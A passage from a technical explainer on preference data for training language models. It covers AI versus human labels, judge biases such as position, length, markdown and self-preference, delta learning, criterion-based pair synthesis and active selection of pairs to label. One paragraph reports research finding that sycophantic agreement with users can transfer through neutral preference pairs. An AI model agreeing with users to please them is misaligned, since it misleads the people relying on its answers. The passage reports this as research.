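| Harmless dialogue: responses judged harmless | 76% | 88% |

The small differences in the first two rows could be due to chance. AI labels did better in the third, but the human labels came from HH-RLHF, whose labellers often disagreed with Anthropic's researchers, so they may have been a weak baseline. A judge no larger than the policy did nearly as well on summaries (68%). Mixing human and AI labels did no better than using human labels alone.

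Lambert points out that early studies of this kind tested a narrow range of chat tasks. He cites later work with broader tests, in which the best results came from sending the hardest comparisons to people and the rest to AI judges.

### UltraFeedback and Tülu 3

Lee and colleagues relabelled existing pairs, whereas Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, built a new dataset whose design many open datasets then followed. They took 63,967 prompts from six public datasets and collected answers to each from four models drawn at random from a pool of 17. The pool included large and small models from the same families so that a family's style would appear in both good and bad responses, since a reward model might otherwise learn to reward the style.

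GPT-4 then scored each response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It used a written description of what each score meant, and gave a reason for every score. It scored all four responses to a prompt together, to keep the scores consistent.

*Tulu 3* (2024), the report on a family of open models from the research institute Ai2, updates this recipe with newer models in the pool, some on-policy responses, and GPT-4o as the scorer. The team averages the four scores for each response, takes the response with the highest average as chosen, and picks the rejected one at random from those with lower averages. If the averages are 4.5, 4.0, 3.25 and 2.0, the quality gap between the chosen and rejected responses can be 0.5, 1.25 or 2.5 points.

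The 64,000-pair version of UltraFeedback uses only one of the six possible pairs of responses per prompt. Expanding it to 383,000 pairs by adding other combinations of the same responses did not improve the trained models on average, but adding new prompts helped.

The final set for the 8-billion-parameter model has 271,409 pairs. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) estimate that labelling with GPT-4o cost about $10,000, or roughly four cents a prompt. Each prompt needs 16 scores, so one score costs about a quarter of a cent. They also matched the resulting model's performance using pairs that need no judge.

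The choice of judge made little difference. The team had five models label the same 10,000 prompts and trained a policy on each set of labels. The policies' average benchmark scores ranged from 56.6, with Llama 3.1 70B as judge, to 57.3, with GPT-4o. This is reassuring for anyone who can't afford the best judge, but the test can't reveal a fault that all five judges share. Most of the benchmarks also measured knowledge, mathematics, coding or following exact instructions, where a judge's stylistic preferences would hardly show in the scores.

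### Are AI labels really less noisy?

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data have high noise (errors that vary from label to label) and low bias (errors in a consistent direction), while AI preference data have low noise and high bias. Collecting more labels reduces noise but doesn't correct a judge's fixed bias. For example, if three labellers are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority vote is right 78% of the time.

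Human labels are noisy. Cui and colleagues had three students compare 400 pairs, with ties allowed, and any two of them agreed on only 55% to 58%, where guessing would give 33%. GPT-4 agreed with individual students 59.7% of the time, slightly more often than they agreed with each other, and with their majority vote 68.6% of the time. More expert labellers also disagree. In *Who Judges Matters*, by Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), two language-technology researchers gave the same verdict on 266 of 400 pairs. The "low bias" half of the rule is less certain, because people also share tastes that have little to do with quality.

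AI judges usually give the same verdict when asked the same question again with randomness minimised, but they sometimes change it when the two responses are swapped. Norman and colleagues asked 16 of their judges the same questions several times at the lowest randomness setting. Reliability averaged 0.94 on MT-Bench, a set of comparisons with expert human labels, where 1 would mean identical verdicts every time. Earlier studies they cite found that a judge may repeat as few as 70% of its verdicts at a higher randomness setting. Even at the lowest setting, swapping the two responses changed the median judge's verdict on 9% of MT-Bench pairs and 17% of the harder JudgeBench pairs, and it changed GPT-4o-mini's verdict on 38% of JudgeBench pairs.

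A judge can be consistent because it is biased. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge in the study, with a reliability of 0.99, but it also had the strongest bias towards one answer position. A developer who checked only repeatability would have rated it the best of the group. AI labels therefore fit the "low noise" half of the rule only while the prompt, including the order of the answers, stays the same.

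### First answers, long answers and familiar answers

The measured size of a bias depends heavily on the test. Norman and colleagues and Soumik both tested the five judges in the table below, but got very different results for length bias. The first two columns of figures come from Norman and colleagues and the last two from Soumik.

| Judge | Lean towards one position | Correlation of verdict with length | Preference for a padded answer | Preference for markdown |
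|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.002 | 0.003 | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 0.001 | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.008 | 0.004 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
| GPT-4o | 0.045 | 0.003 | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.057 | 0.001 | +0.44 | +0.40 |

The position figure is the distance from an even split, so Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured one position in 62.5% of verdicts. Newer judges in the study weren't all better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.004, but GPT-5.4 scored 0.083. Soumik found almost no position bias in the five judges, at most 0.04, but he tested them on pairs of identical responses and allowed ties. A judge that favours the first answer when the choice is hard can still declare a tie when the two texts are identical.

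Norman and colleagues checked whether the longer response tended to win in ordinary MT-Bench pairs, and found practically no relationship between length and winning. Soumik expanded responses to nearly three times their length without adding content. A score of +0.40 means the padded version won 40 percentage points more often than the original. The two results are compatible, because differences in quality can outweigh a bias towards padding in ordinary pairs. The bias matters most when two responses are about equally good, and a preference dataset can contain many such pairs.

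Formatting had the largest effect. Soumik compared the same content in plain prose and in markdown, the notation for headings, bold text and bullet points, and every judge favoured markdown. Formatting can make a text easier to read, so he also asked two people to compare 30 of the pairs. They preferred markdown 57% of the time, while four of the five judges preferred it in 73% to 97% of cases. The gap is wide, although 30 pairs is a small sample.

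A judge's favouritism towards its own output is the hardest of these faults to measure, since a good model may prefer its own answers because they are better. Awuni and colleagues had four families of older open models judge one another. They first compared each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others. Qwen looked strongly biased (16 points) and Yi not at all, but Qwen's answers were the best in the group and Yi's the worst. They then compared the support each family got from its own judge with the support it got from the other three judges. By this measure, Qwen and Yi both scored 7.6 points, and the four families ranged from 3.4 to 8.4. Much of the effect was associated with familiarity, as judges tended to favour text they could predict more easily.

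Results for newer models are less consistent. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) tested ten judges, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and found no significant self-preference overall after controlling for quality, although the judges varied considerably. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found self-preference in every judge on medical questions, but its size depended on the measure. For example, Claude Opus ranked its own answer above 99.4% of competitors, but outside judges also ranked Opus first, and it barely inflated its own scores. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes a stricter test that checks whether a judge picks its own wrong answers more often than those of an equally capable model.

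This is a practical problem for datasets whose judge also wrote some of the responses. GPT-4 judged the responses in UltraFeedback and was also one of the 17 models in the pool that wrote them. Four models were drawn per prompt, so GPT-4 would have scored its own response on roughly a quarter of the prompts.

Careful prompting helps some judges. Soumik combined judging in both answer orders with a five-criterion rubric and step-by-step reasoning. Agreement with human labels rose by 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and by 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which reached 71% at about a tenth of a cent per comparison. The gains for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were too small to distinguish from chance. If the judge is weak, using both orders can also erase real preferences. In Awuni and colleagues' panel, 55.4% of verdicts reversed when the answer order changed, so more than half of the comparisons became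 ties.

### Rubrics instead of comparisons

Soumik's rubric applied the same criteria to every prompt. In newer training methods, each prompt has its own rubric, usually written by a language model. Lambert reproduces one for a request to suggest five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibit. Some of its criteria are hard rules, such as requiring exactly five artifacts from different cultures and periods. Others are principles, such as avoiding irrelevant detail. A set of instructions for writing rubrics for science questions specifies 7 to 20 criteria with weights from 1 to 5, and negative weights for common mistakes.

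A rubric for the South African question might give five points for naming Cyril Ramaphosa and two for suggesting a recent source. GPT-4's answer would earn seven points and Flan-T5-XXL's would earn none. Because each response gets its own score, reinforcement learning can use the scores directly, without pairs or a separate reward model. Lambert considers the method established for skills such as scientific reasoning and factuality.

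Marking responses one at a time also removes the problem of order, but self-preference remains. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) used programming problems in which each criterion was a unit test, so the right verdict was known. When code failed a test, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to mark it as passed if GPT-5 had written it as if an unrelated model had. Such errors were rare, since GPT-5's verdicts were 97% accurate overall. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by people, self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. It affected criteria about communication more than criteria about accuracy.

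In a test of following exact instructions, self-preference was milder with rubrics than with pairwise comparison, and a majority vote among five model families reduced it further but did not eliminate it. Pombal and colleagues also suggest using disagreement between judges to flag unreliable criteria. Dropping those criteria could remove matters of taste, as NVIDIA's filter for human labels could.

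### The mix of human and AI labels

*Constitutional AI* is unusual in giving exact numbers, which imply that 57% of the comparisons used to train Anthropic's reward model were labelled by AI. Much less information is available about current models. Lambert says NVIDIA combines human preference data with feedback from language models, and that Anthropic uses Constitutional AI for Claude, but he gives no proportions. OpenAI's Project Lily shows that the company still pays people to rate replies in 2026, but not how much those ratings count in training.

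Academic studies often find that AI labels do about as well as human ones, yet according to Lambert the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a major competitive advantage. They may know something that the published tests don't show, or they may be paying for human labels out of habit. One possible reason to keep paying is that human labels give finer control over how a product behaves, but Lambert says nobody has studied whether they do. Liu and colleagues describe recent theoretical work that combines many biased AI labels with a few good human ones and gives conditions under which the combination recovers human preferences.

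## Constructing pairs whose better answer is known in advance

A team can avoid labelling by producing the two responses in a way that should make one better. The main risks are that some pairs lack the intended difference, or that the responses also differ in other ways and the model learns those differences instead.

### Right answers and followed instructions

Problems with checkable answers are the simplest case. A model attempts each problem several times and a program checks the answers, as in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A correct attempt becomes the chosen response and an incorrect one becomes the rejected response. Lee, Zhou and colleagues at Capital One built such pairs for *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) from a public collection of mathematics problems, each with two to four attempts by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They dropped problems whose attempts were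 all correct or all incorrect, because a pair needs one of each.

The order of such a pair is about as certain as a label can be, but it may matter less than one would expect. Lee and colleagues took 3,500 problems and built four datasets from a smaller model's answers, preferring correct over incorrect, correct over correct, incorrect over incorrect, and incorrect over correct. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on each with DPO. Its mathematics score was about 71.1% before training and between 71.9% and 73.0% afterwards. Correct over incorrect did best, but even the pairs that marked the wrong answer as better produced a gain. Lee and colleagues conclude that much of what the model learns comes from the quality of the reasoning, not the final answer. A higher benchmark score therefore does not show that a dataset's labels are correct.

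Pairs can also come from an instruction that a program can check. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook, Lambert asks GPT-4.5 for a short poem about a goldfish in which each sentence starts with the letter g, and gets one that opens "Golden swimmer, circling slow". He then asks for a goldfish poem without mentioning the letter, and gets one that opens "In circles bright, the goldfish glides". The preference pair uses the first request as the prompt, the first poem as the chosen response and the second as the rejected one. If the prompt left out the letter instruction, there would be no reason to expect either poem to win.

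Lambert notes that the second poem is also worse as a poem. A model trained on the pair therefore learns something about poetry as well as about following instructions, and the label doesn't separate the two. This does no harm here, but with a more awkward instruction, the response that follows it could be the worse-written one, and training on the pair would then reward worse writing.

### Delta learning

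Most requests have no answer or instruction that a program can check, but delta learning, proposed by Geng and colleagues, works with any prompt. One model writes the chosen response, and a smaller, weaker model, usually from the same family, writes the rejected one. The "delta" is the quality gap between them. Geng and colleagues hypothesize that learning to prefer the chosen response can improve a model even when neither response is better than what it already writes, in which case imitating the chosen response would be useless or harmful.

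The first test used a quality that is easy to count, the number of bold section headings in a response. Llama 3.2 3B wrote an average of 5.9 headings per response before training.

| Training | Headings per response |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Imitate responses with 9 headings | 24.6 |
| Imitate responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| Imitate responses with 2 headings | 2.9 |
| Prefer 3 headings over 2 (DPO) | 81.1 |
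| Prefer 2 headings over 3 (DPO) | 1.1 |
| Prefer 3 headings over a different response with 3 (DPO) | 6.1 |

Training the model to imitate responses with three headings lowered the number of headings it wrote, while training it to prefer three headings over two raised the number far beyond anything in the data. The last two rows show that DPO alone doesn't cause the increase. But 81.1 headings is absurd, since the trained model turned nearly every word into a heading. It learned from the pairs that more headings are better, but the pairs contained nothing about when to stop.

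The next experiment used pairs that differed in general quality. Training Llama 3.1 8B to prefer its own answers to those of a 3B model from the same family raised its average on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 64.3. Training it with the order reversed lowered the average to 63.2, and training it to imitate its own answers lowered it to 62.7. These differences are small, but reversing the labels removed the gain, unlike in the mathematics experiment.

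For a full-scale test, Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and starting model of the Tülu 3 recipe but removed its GPT-4o judge and the large models that generated its responses. Qwen 2.5 3B generated every chosen response and Qwen 2.5 1.5B every rejected one. Generating the responses took about 6% as much computation as in the original recipe. Training on these pairs raised the starting model's average on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original Tülu 3 data. The 3B model that generated the chosen responses scored only 57.5.

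More than a third of the total gain came from AlpacaEval 2, in which an AI judge compares chat answers, so the judge's preferences could have inflated the result. Without that benchmark, the two datasets still tie at 66.1.

Model size was a reasonable substitute for a judge. When GPT-4o relabelled the same pairs, its labels matched the size-based order 80.5% of the time, and training on GPT-4o's labels gave a slightly lower average of 62.9.

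The team also tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Results improved as the quality gap grew to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Two pairings, 72B over 32B and 72B over 14B, made the model worse than before training. In both cases, DPO lowered the probability of the chosen responses as well as the rejected ones. The researchers suspect this does most harm when both responses are much better than the model's own, because training then suppresses good behaviour.

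They also prove that delta learning can work for logistic regression, a simple method for sorting inputs into two classes. In their setting, each classifier is a direction in space, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between that direction and the true one. A classifier with 70% accuracy is 54 degrees off, and one with 60% accuracy is 72 degrees off. Let $\theta_c$ be the better of these two "teachers" and $\theta_r$ the worse. A student that learns to prefer the better teacher's labels moves, on average, in the direction

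$$\frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|} - \frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}$$

Each teacher's component in the correct direction is the cosine of its angle to that direction, which is 0.59 for the better teacher and 0.31 for the worse. Subtracting the worse teacher from the better one leaves a component of 0.28 in the correct direction, even if the student is already more accurate than both. The rest of the difference comes from the teachers' errors. It can cancel the benefit if it aligns with the student's own errors, but random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such teacher pairs would improve a student that is already 80% accurate. However, training has to stop in time, or the student also learns the teachers' errors.

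This last result assumes that the teachers' errors point in random directions. Real language models have consistent tendencies, and a dataset built from just two of them repeats the same differences in every pair.

### What else differs between two models

Ai2 used delta learning for its Olmo 3 models, with Qwen3 32B writing the chosen responses and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected ones. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on these models, describes steps to widen the quality gap between the two responses as critical to making good pairs. The larger model also wrote longer responses. To keep the policy from just learning to write more, the team limited the difference in length between chosen and rejected responses to 100 tokens in its chat and multi-turn data.

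That filter deals with length but leaves other habits in place. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculate how much such a habit gives away. Let $p_c$ be the share of the larger model's answers that have some feature, such as bullet points, and $p_r$ the share of the smaller model's answers that have it. Someone who guessed the chosen response from that feature alone, and tossed a coin when both or neither had it, would be right with probability

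$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If the larger model uses bullet points in 70% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, a guesser who looks only at bullet points can identify the larger model's answer 70% of the time. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't change this. Averaging across subjects can also hide the difference, for example if the larger model uses more bullet points for code but fewer for mathematics.

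The chosen response was the longer one in 82% of the pairs from Qwen3 4B and 0.6B, compared with 55% in a dataset built from many models and an AI judge. Pairs from Olmo 2 models had almost no length bias. Curci and colleagues therefore trained a simple classifier on only the formatting features of answers to school mathematics problems. For one model pair, it separated chosen from rejected responses perfectly, and for another it ranked them correctly 83% of the time.

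They then trained a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on the judged dataset and on versions of it that were each rewritten by a single pair of models. The judged data raised the model's benchmark average by 4.8 points, while the single-pair versions lowered it by 0.1 on average. During training, policies were about 27 percentage points better at telling chosen from rejected responses in the single-pair data, so they had evidently learned to recognise something about those responses that didn't help on the benchmarks.

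This is hard to reconcile with the results of Geng and colleagues, whose pairs worked as well as judged data on both a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and Tülu 3. The two teams used different models to write the responses, trained mostly different models and tested them on different benchmarks. Curci and colleagues tested the Qwen3 pair from Olmo 3 but not the Qwen 2.5 pair from the original recipe. Delta learning can work, but its success seems to depend on which two models write the responses.

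Using more models helps somewhat. Curci and colleagues drew responses from nine models, which they sorted into three tiers by benchmark results. Three of the four models they trained improved more than with single pairs of models. Gemma 2 2B, for example, gained 2.0 points instead of 0.8. The results were still well below those from judged data.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a tendency to agree with the user, an unwanted habit that doesn't show up in formatting, can spread through preference pairs on neutral subjects. Its experiments include delta-learning data.

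The larger model's answer is also sometimes the worse one. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, compared size-based labels with known answers. In roughly four fifths of pairs, both answers were right or both were wrong, so this comparison couldn't show which was better. In the remaining mathematics pairs, the larger model was right only about 66% of the time, a flip rate of about one third. On questions that required searching for information, it was right in 84% to 89% of such pairs.

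Training on these noisy pairs still improved the student model, as expected from the logistic-regression proof. Pairs from ZeroSearch, another family of search models, lowered the student's score by 1.3 points. Sun and colleagues suspect that the two ZeroSearch models learned different things because they trained on simulated searches of different difficulty, so the larger model was not simply a better version of the smaller.

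### Building a pair around one criterion

In *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis*, Wang, Lu and colleagues at Tencent (2026) try to control what the two responses differ in. Their method, CAPS, starts with a written criterion, such as "cite primary sources". For most criteria, a language model writes ten user requests for which the criterion might matter, and a mix of models produces 20 responses to each request.

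Two AI judges then score every response from 1 to 10. One is given the criterion and scores how well the response meets it, while the other scores overall quality without seeing the criterion. Each judge scores each response three times, and CAPS keeps the middle score.

CAPS next checks whether the criterion matters for the request. It divides the responses into those that meet the criterion, with a criterion score above 7, and those that violate it, with a score below 7. The difference between the two groups' average overall quality scores, divided by the typical spread within the groups, must be between 0.5 and 2. A lower value suggests that the criterion is irrelevant, as citing legal sources would be for a story. A very high value often reflects an obvious failure, such as answering in the wrong language, from which the policy learns little beyond a surface cue.

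The last step selects pairs in which the criterion accounts for much of the difference. If $\Delta_A$ is the gap in criterion scores and $\Delta_B$ the gap in overall quality scores, CAPS calculates

$$\text{attribution ratio} = \frac{\Delta_A}{\max(\Delta_A, \Delta_B)}$$

and requires a ratio of at least 0.6. The chosen response must also win on both scores. In one pair, the user wants several simple ways to say "thank you for your help". The chosen response offers varied phrases, while the rejected one lists five that are nearly identical. The judge who knows the criterion gives them 9 and 5, and the other gives them 10 and 9. The gaps are 4 and 1, so the ratio is 1. With gaps of 2 and 5 the ratio would be 0.4, and CAPS would drop the pair.

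The ratio does not rule out other differences between the two answers. In this example the chosen list is also about twice as long, so a policy could learn from it to produce longer lists. Both judges are DeepSeek-V3.2 with different prompts, and any bias they share can pass through the filters.

Wang and colleagues at Tencent compared 20,000 CAPS pairs with 35,000 human-labelled pairs from HelpSteer3, using DPO to train Qwen3-8B on each set.

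| Benchmark | Before training | HelpSteer3 | CAPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (exact instructions) | 82.3 | 84.5 | 86.3 |
| IFBench (harder exact instructions) | 25.7 | 32.3 | 35.0 |
| AlpacaEval (chat) | 57.0 | 66.5 | 68.6 |
| Creative Writing | 59.0 | 59.0 | 74.5 |

CAPS also won on all four with a 14-billion-parameter model. It still relied on human labels, because the team extracted its general criteria from the HelpSteer3 pairs. The CAPS responses also came from newer models, which may explain part of the advantage. Each result comes from a single training run.

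A comparison within one pool of responses is more informative. On IFBench, randomly ordered pairs gave 29.7, selection with either judge alone gave 31.0 or 31.7, and the full method gave 35.0. Much of the gain therefore comes from the choice of pairs. With criteria from Chinese law, random pairs lowered a legal benchmark score from 41.3 to 33.4, while CAPS raised it to 47.9. Two fluent legal answers can rely on different statutes, so random labelling often marks the answer that uses the wrong law as the better one.

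The filtering is expensive. For medical questions, the team generated almost 900,000 responses and made 5.4 million judge calls to obtain about 2,000 pairs. This cost an estimated $1,600 to $1,900, or nearly a dollar a pair, which is close to Lambert's lowest price for a human comparison.

### Failed responses that suit another prompt

A rejected response may be good in another context. The goldfish poem without the letter g is a fine answer to a request that never mentions the letter. If such responses appear in training only as the rejected ones, the policy may learn to avoid them everywhere. *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis* (BPS; Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), from a separate team at the video company Kuaishou, adds a second pair in which the failed response wins.

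The team started with 2,000 prompts containing instructions that a program can check, and sampled three responses to each from Qwen3-4B, the model they wanted to train. In 3,420 cases, the response followed some of the instructions but not all. The team used a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to generate an explanation of what had gone wrong, then sampled a new response from Qwen with that explanation as a hint. If the new response followed every instruction, it became the chosen response and the failed one became the rejected response. This produced 1,443 ordinary pairs.

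Gemini then looked for failed responses that were truthful, coherent and complete, and for each one wrote a new prompt that the response would satisfy. Another check removed prompts that gave away the response or left the better answer unclear. Of 316 candidates, 282 passed and became reverse pairs.

In one case, the prompt asks which country has the world's largest clock and requires the answer in Ukrainian. Qwen instead names the world's largest country, Russia, and gives its area. The corrected response names Saudi Arabia and is preferred under the original prompt. The new prompt asks for the largest country and its area, so the answer about Russia is preferred. Most reverse pairs involve milder failures, such as the wrong number of paragraphs or a missing keyword.

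Wang and colleagues at Kuaishou tested what the policy had learned on 146 held-out pairs of responses. They counted a pair as correctly ordered if training had raised the chosen response's probability per token more than the rejected one's. After training on ordinary pairs alone, the model ordered 99.3% of pairs correctly under the original prompts but only 6.8% under the new ones. It had learned to rank the failed responses lower almost regardless of the prompt. Including the reverse pairs in training raised these figures to 100% and 62.3%, but the average margin under the new prompts was close to zero.

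The extra pairs had to make sense to have this effect. Repeating 282 ordinary pairs left the result at 6.8%, and reversing the broken instructions mechanically, without describing what the response had achieved, raised it only to 32.9%. The labels seem sound, since in a blind check of 200 reverse pairs, the majority of three human annotators agreed with the intended order for 99% of them.

Ordinary pairs also increased the model's average response length on IFBench from 1,584 tokens to 5,920, possibly because a longer answer has more chances to satisfy every instruction. With reverse pairs, the average was 2,565. In conversations with several turns, ordinary pairs lowered the third-turn score from 69.5 to 66.1, while BPS raised it to 70.5.

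On IFBench itself, the advantage depends on when training stops. BPS scored 35.5 after 100 training steps, against 34.4 for ordinary pairs, but ordinary pairs had reached 36.2 after 60 steps. Raising the number of reverse pairs from about 20 to 30 per 100 ordinary pairs lowered the score to 32.8.

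## Choosing which comparisons are worth a label

Generating responses is cheap compared with paying people to judge them. Sixteen responses to one prompt make 120 possible pairs, and a team on a tight budget may be able to label only one. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) therefore recommends generating many responses and labelling only the most informative pairs. The team still has to decide which models should write the responses and how to recognise informative pairs before labelling them.

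### The model's own responses or a pool of others

*P²-DPO* (2026), a paper on models that answer questions about images, gives a mathematical argument for using the model's own responses. DPO measures how much more likely a response has become relative to the starting model, which is misleading if the starting model would almost never write it. Suppose training raises the probability of a short chosen answer from one in $10^{15}$ to one in $10^{5}$, and the rejected answer's probability stays the same. The log-ratio is 23, so with $\beta$ at 0.1 the implied probability of the correct preference is already 0.91. The factor that scales DPO's update has therefore shrunk from 0.5 to 0.09, even though the model would still give the chosen answer only once in 100,000 tries.

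Experiments also support training a model on its own responses. In the multilingual experiments in *CroCo* (2026), EuroLLM-9B did better when trained on its own responses in 10 of 14 settings. Training it on responses from aya-3B improved it by at most 1.7 points and often not at all. The paper attributes the gap to the responses' origin, but aya-3B is also smaller, so its responses may simply have been worse.

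In *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared two sources of response pairs during online training. The final win rate was 92.5% when both responses came from the current policy, and 91.7% when one came from the previous version and the other from the starting model. They suspect that the policy learned little from the mixed pairs because they were too easy.

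On-policy data are more expensive because online methods need a judge throughout training. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes a compromise in which a team generates one batch of on-policy pairs before training and mixes it with an existing dataset. Teams that train on the two kinds of data in sequence usually put the on-policy data last. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) explains that the opposite order would end training on responses unlike the model's own, which is the problem on-policy data are meant to solve.

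Responses from a pool of other models vary more in quality, and the same dataset can be used to train many policies. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) tested how much this variation matters by training the same 8-billion-parameter model on pairs from different pools. A pool of 30 models raised its benchmark average by 11.2 points. The 15 smallest alone raised it by 7.3 points, but the 15 largest raised it by only 1.7, apparently because their answers were too similar in quality. Combining the five largest and five smallest raised it by 9.0 points and required generating only a third as many responses as the full pool.

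### Predict, choose, label, update

Active selection uses the labels collected so far to choose the next pairs to label. Melikidze and colleagues work through the prompts in batches of 64. For each prompt, a reward model predicts the reward of every candidate response and the uncertainty of each prediction. A selection rule then picks one pair of responses, and a judge labels it. The reward model trains on the new and earlier labels, which slightly improves its predictions for the next 64 prompts.

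The uncertainty comes from an ensemble, here 20 small networks that all take the same language model's internal representation of a response as input. The predicted reward is the average of their scores, and the uncertainty is the standard deviation of those scores multiplied by a constant that the developer chooses. The networks' scores could differ only by a constant offset, so a penalty keeps them centred. Another penalty holds each network near its own random starting point so that their predictions don't converge too early.

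Suppose four models answer the question about the South African president, and the ensemble gives these invented predictions:

| Response | Predicted reward | Uncertainty | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: names Ramaphosa, suggests checking | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.8 to 2.2 |
| B: names Ramaphosa in a long history of the office | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| C: names Zuma | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 to 1.7 |
| D: describes the South African flag | −1.0 | 0.3 | −1.3 to −0.7 |

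Random selection gives each of the six pairs the same chance. The other two rules use the top of each range, $\overline{r}$, and the bottom, $\underline{r}$, to calculate the highest and lowest plausible probability that response $i$ beats response $j$:

$$\overline{p}_{ij} = \sigma(\overline{r}_i - \underline{r}_j), \qquad \underline{p}_{ij} = \sigma(\underline{r}_i - \overline{r}_j)$$

The largest-uncertainty rule selects the pair with the widest interval between these two. Here that is B and C, where B's chance of winning could be anywhere from 29% to 89%. The largest-optimistic-gap rule uses only $\overline{p}$ and selects the pair where it is highest. Here that is B and D, where B would win 98% of the time in the best case. A has a higher predicted reward than B, but its best case against D is slightly lower, at 97%.

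Uncertainty about the label differs from uncertainty about the reward. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) separates them using a measure called information gain. Suppose the ensemble's average prediction is 50% for two pairs of responses. For the first pair, every network rates the responses as equally good and predicts 50%, so a label would not show which network is right. For the second, half the networks predict 95% and half predict 5%, so a label would be strong evidence against one half. Information gain is the entropy (unpredictability, in bits) of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. It is 0 bits for the first pair and 0.71 for the second.

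### Nine rules on the same prompts

Melikidze and colleagues compared nine selection rules on about 61,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. They used 30 open models from 12 families, ranging from 0.5 to 671 billion parameters. A Qwen 3 model with 235 billion parameters judged the responses on UltraFeedback's four qualities.

Four of the rules do not use predicted rewards. The first is random selection. The second, the original UltraFeedback recipe, scores four responses and pairs the best with a random other one. The third, MaxMin, scores all 30 and pairs the best with the worst. The fourth, DeltaQwen, is delta learning with a fixed pair of models, and it always prefers the response from Qwen3 32B to the one from Qwen3 0.6B.

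Three rules come from research on dueling bandits. In a bandit problem, a gambler looks for the best slot machine while losing as little as possible along the way. In the dueling version, the gambler tries two machines at a time and learns only which did better. InfoMax is the largest-uncertainty rule from the example. Double Thompson sampling (DTS) draws a random value from each response's plausible range and takes the response with the highest value, then draws again until a different response has the highest value. MaxMinLCB takes the response with the best worst-case result against any rival, and pairs it with the rival that produces that result. In the example, both DTS and MaxMinLCB would pick A and B, the two strongest answers.

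The team's own two rules instead select pairs with a large quality gap. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest optimistic estimate of that gap. Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS) pairs the response that scores highest in one set of random draws with the one that scores lowest in another. In the example, DRTS would pair D with A three quarters of the time and with B otherwise.

For each rule, the team trained a policy with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The policy column below shows the policy's average gain on four benchmarks, covering mathematics, exact instruction-following, truthfulness and chat. The last column shows the reward model's gain on RewardBench 2, a test for reward models. All gains are in percentage points.

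| Rule | Responses to judge per prompt | Quality gap (1–5 scale) | Policy | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | 0.96 | +4.6 | +27.8 |
| UltraFeedback | 4 | 0.94 | +3.6 | +28.7 |
| MaxMin | 30 | 3.32 | +11.1 | +31.8 |
| DeltaQwen | 0 | 1.63 | +13.7 | +10.0 |
| InfoMax | 2 | 0.51 | +1.6 | +29.7 |
| DTS | 2 | 0.27 | +2.3 | +22.4 |
| MaxMinLCB | 2 | 0.18 | +1.6 | +23.0 |
| DRTS | 2 | 2.78 | +12.7 | +31.2 |
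| DeltaUCB | 2 | 2.59 | +12.0 | +33.9 |

The four rules with the largest quality gaps between paired responses produced by far the best policies. DTS and MaxMinLCB found excellent responses, as intended, but paired them with others almost as good. InfoMax mostly picked responses from small, older models, whose quality was hard to predict, so even the chosen responses in its pairs averaged only 3.7 out of 5.

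AlpacaEval 2, the chat benchmark, accounts for much of the policy gain. Without it, DRTS's lead over random selection shrinks, with gains of 8.3 and 3.6 points respectively. DRTS also moves slightly ahead of DeltaQwen, which gains 7.7.

The reward model trained on DeltaQwen's pairs gained only about a third as much as the one trained on random pairs. A reward model has to score answers from any source, but the answers in DeltaQwen's pairs come from only two models. Melikidze and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to this lack of variety, which fits the finding of Curci and colleagues that, when the same two models are always compared, formatting can reveal which one wrote an answer.

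The two new rules' advantage for reward models is less certain. When the team repeated the selection with five random seeds, DRTS gained an average of 27.7 points and DeltaUCB 28.2, about the same as the 27.8 from a single run of random selection. The policy gains held up much better, at 11.4 and 10.1. For the main comparison, the team had used benchmark results to tune the active rules' settings separately for policies and reward models. Random selection has no settings to tune, so the tuning may have widened the difference.

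### One-sixth of the labels

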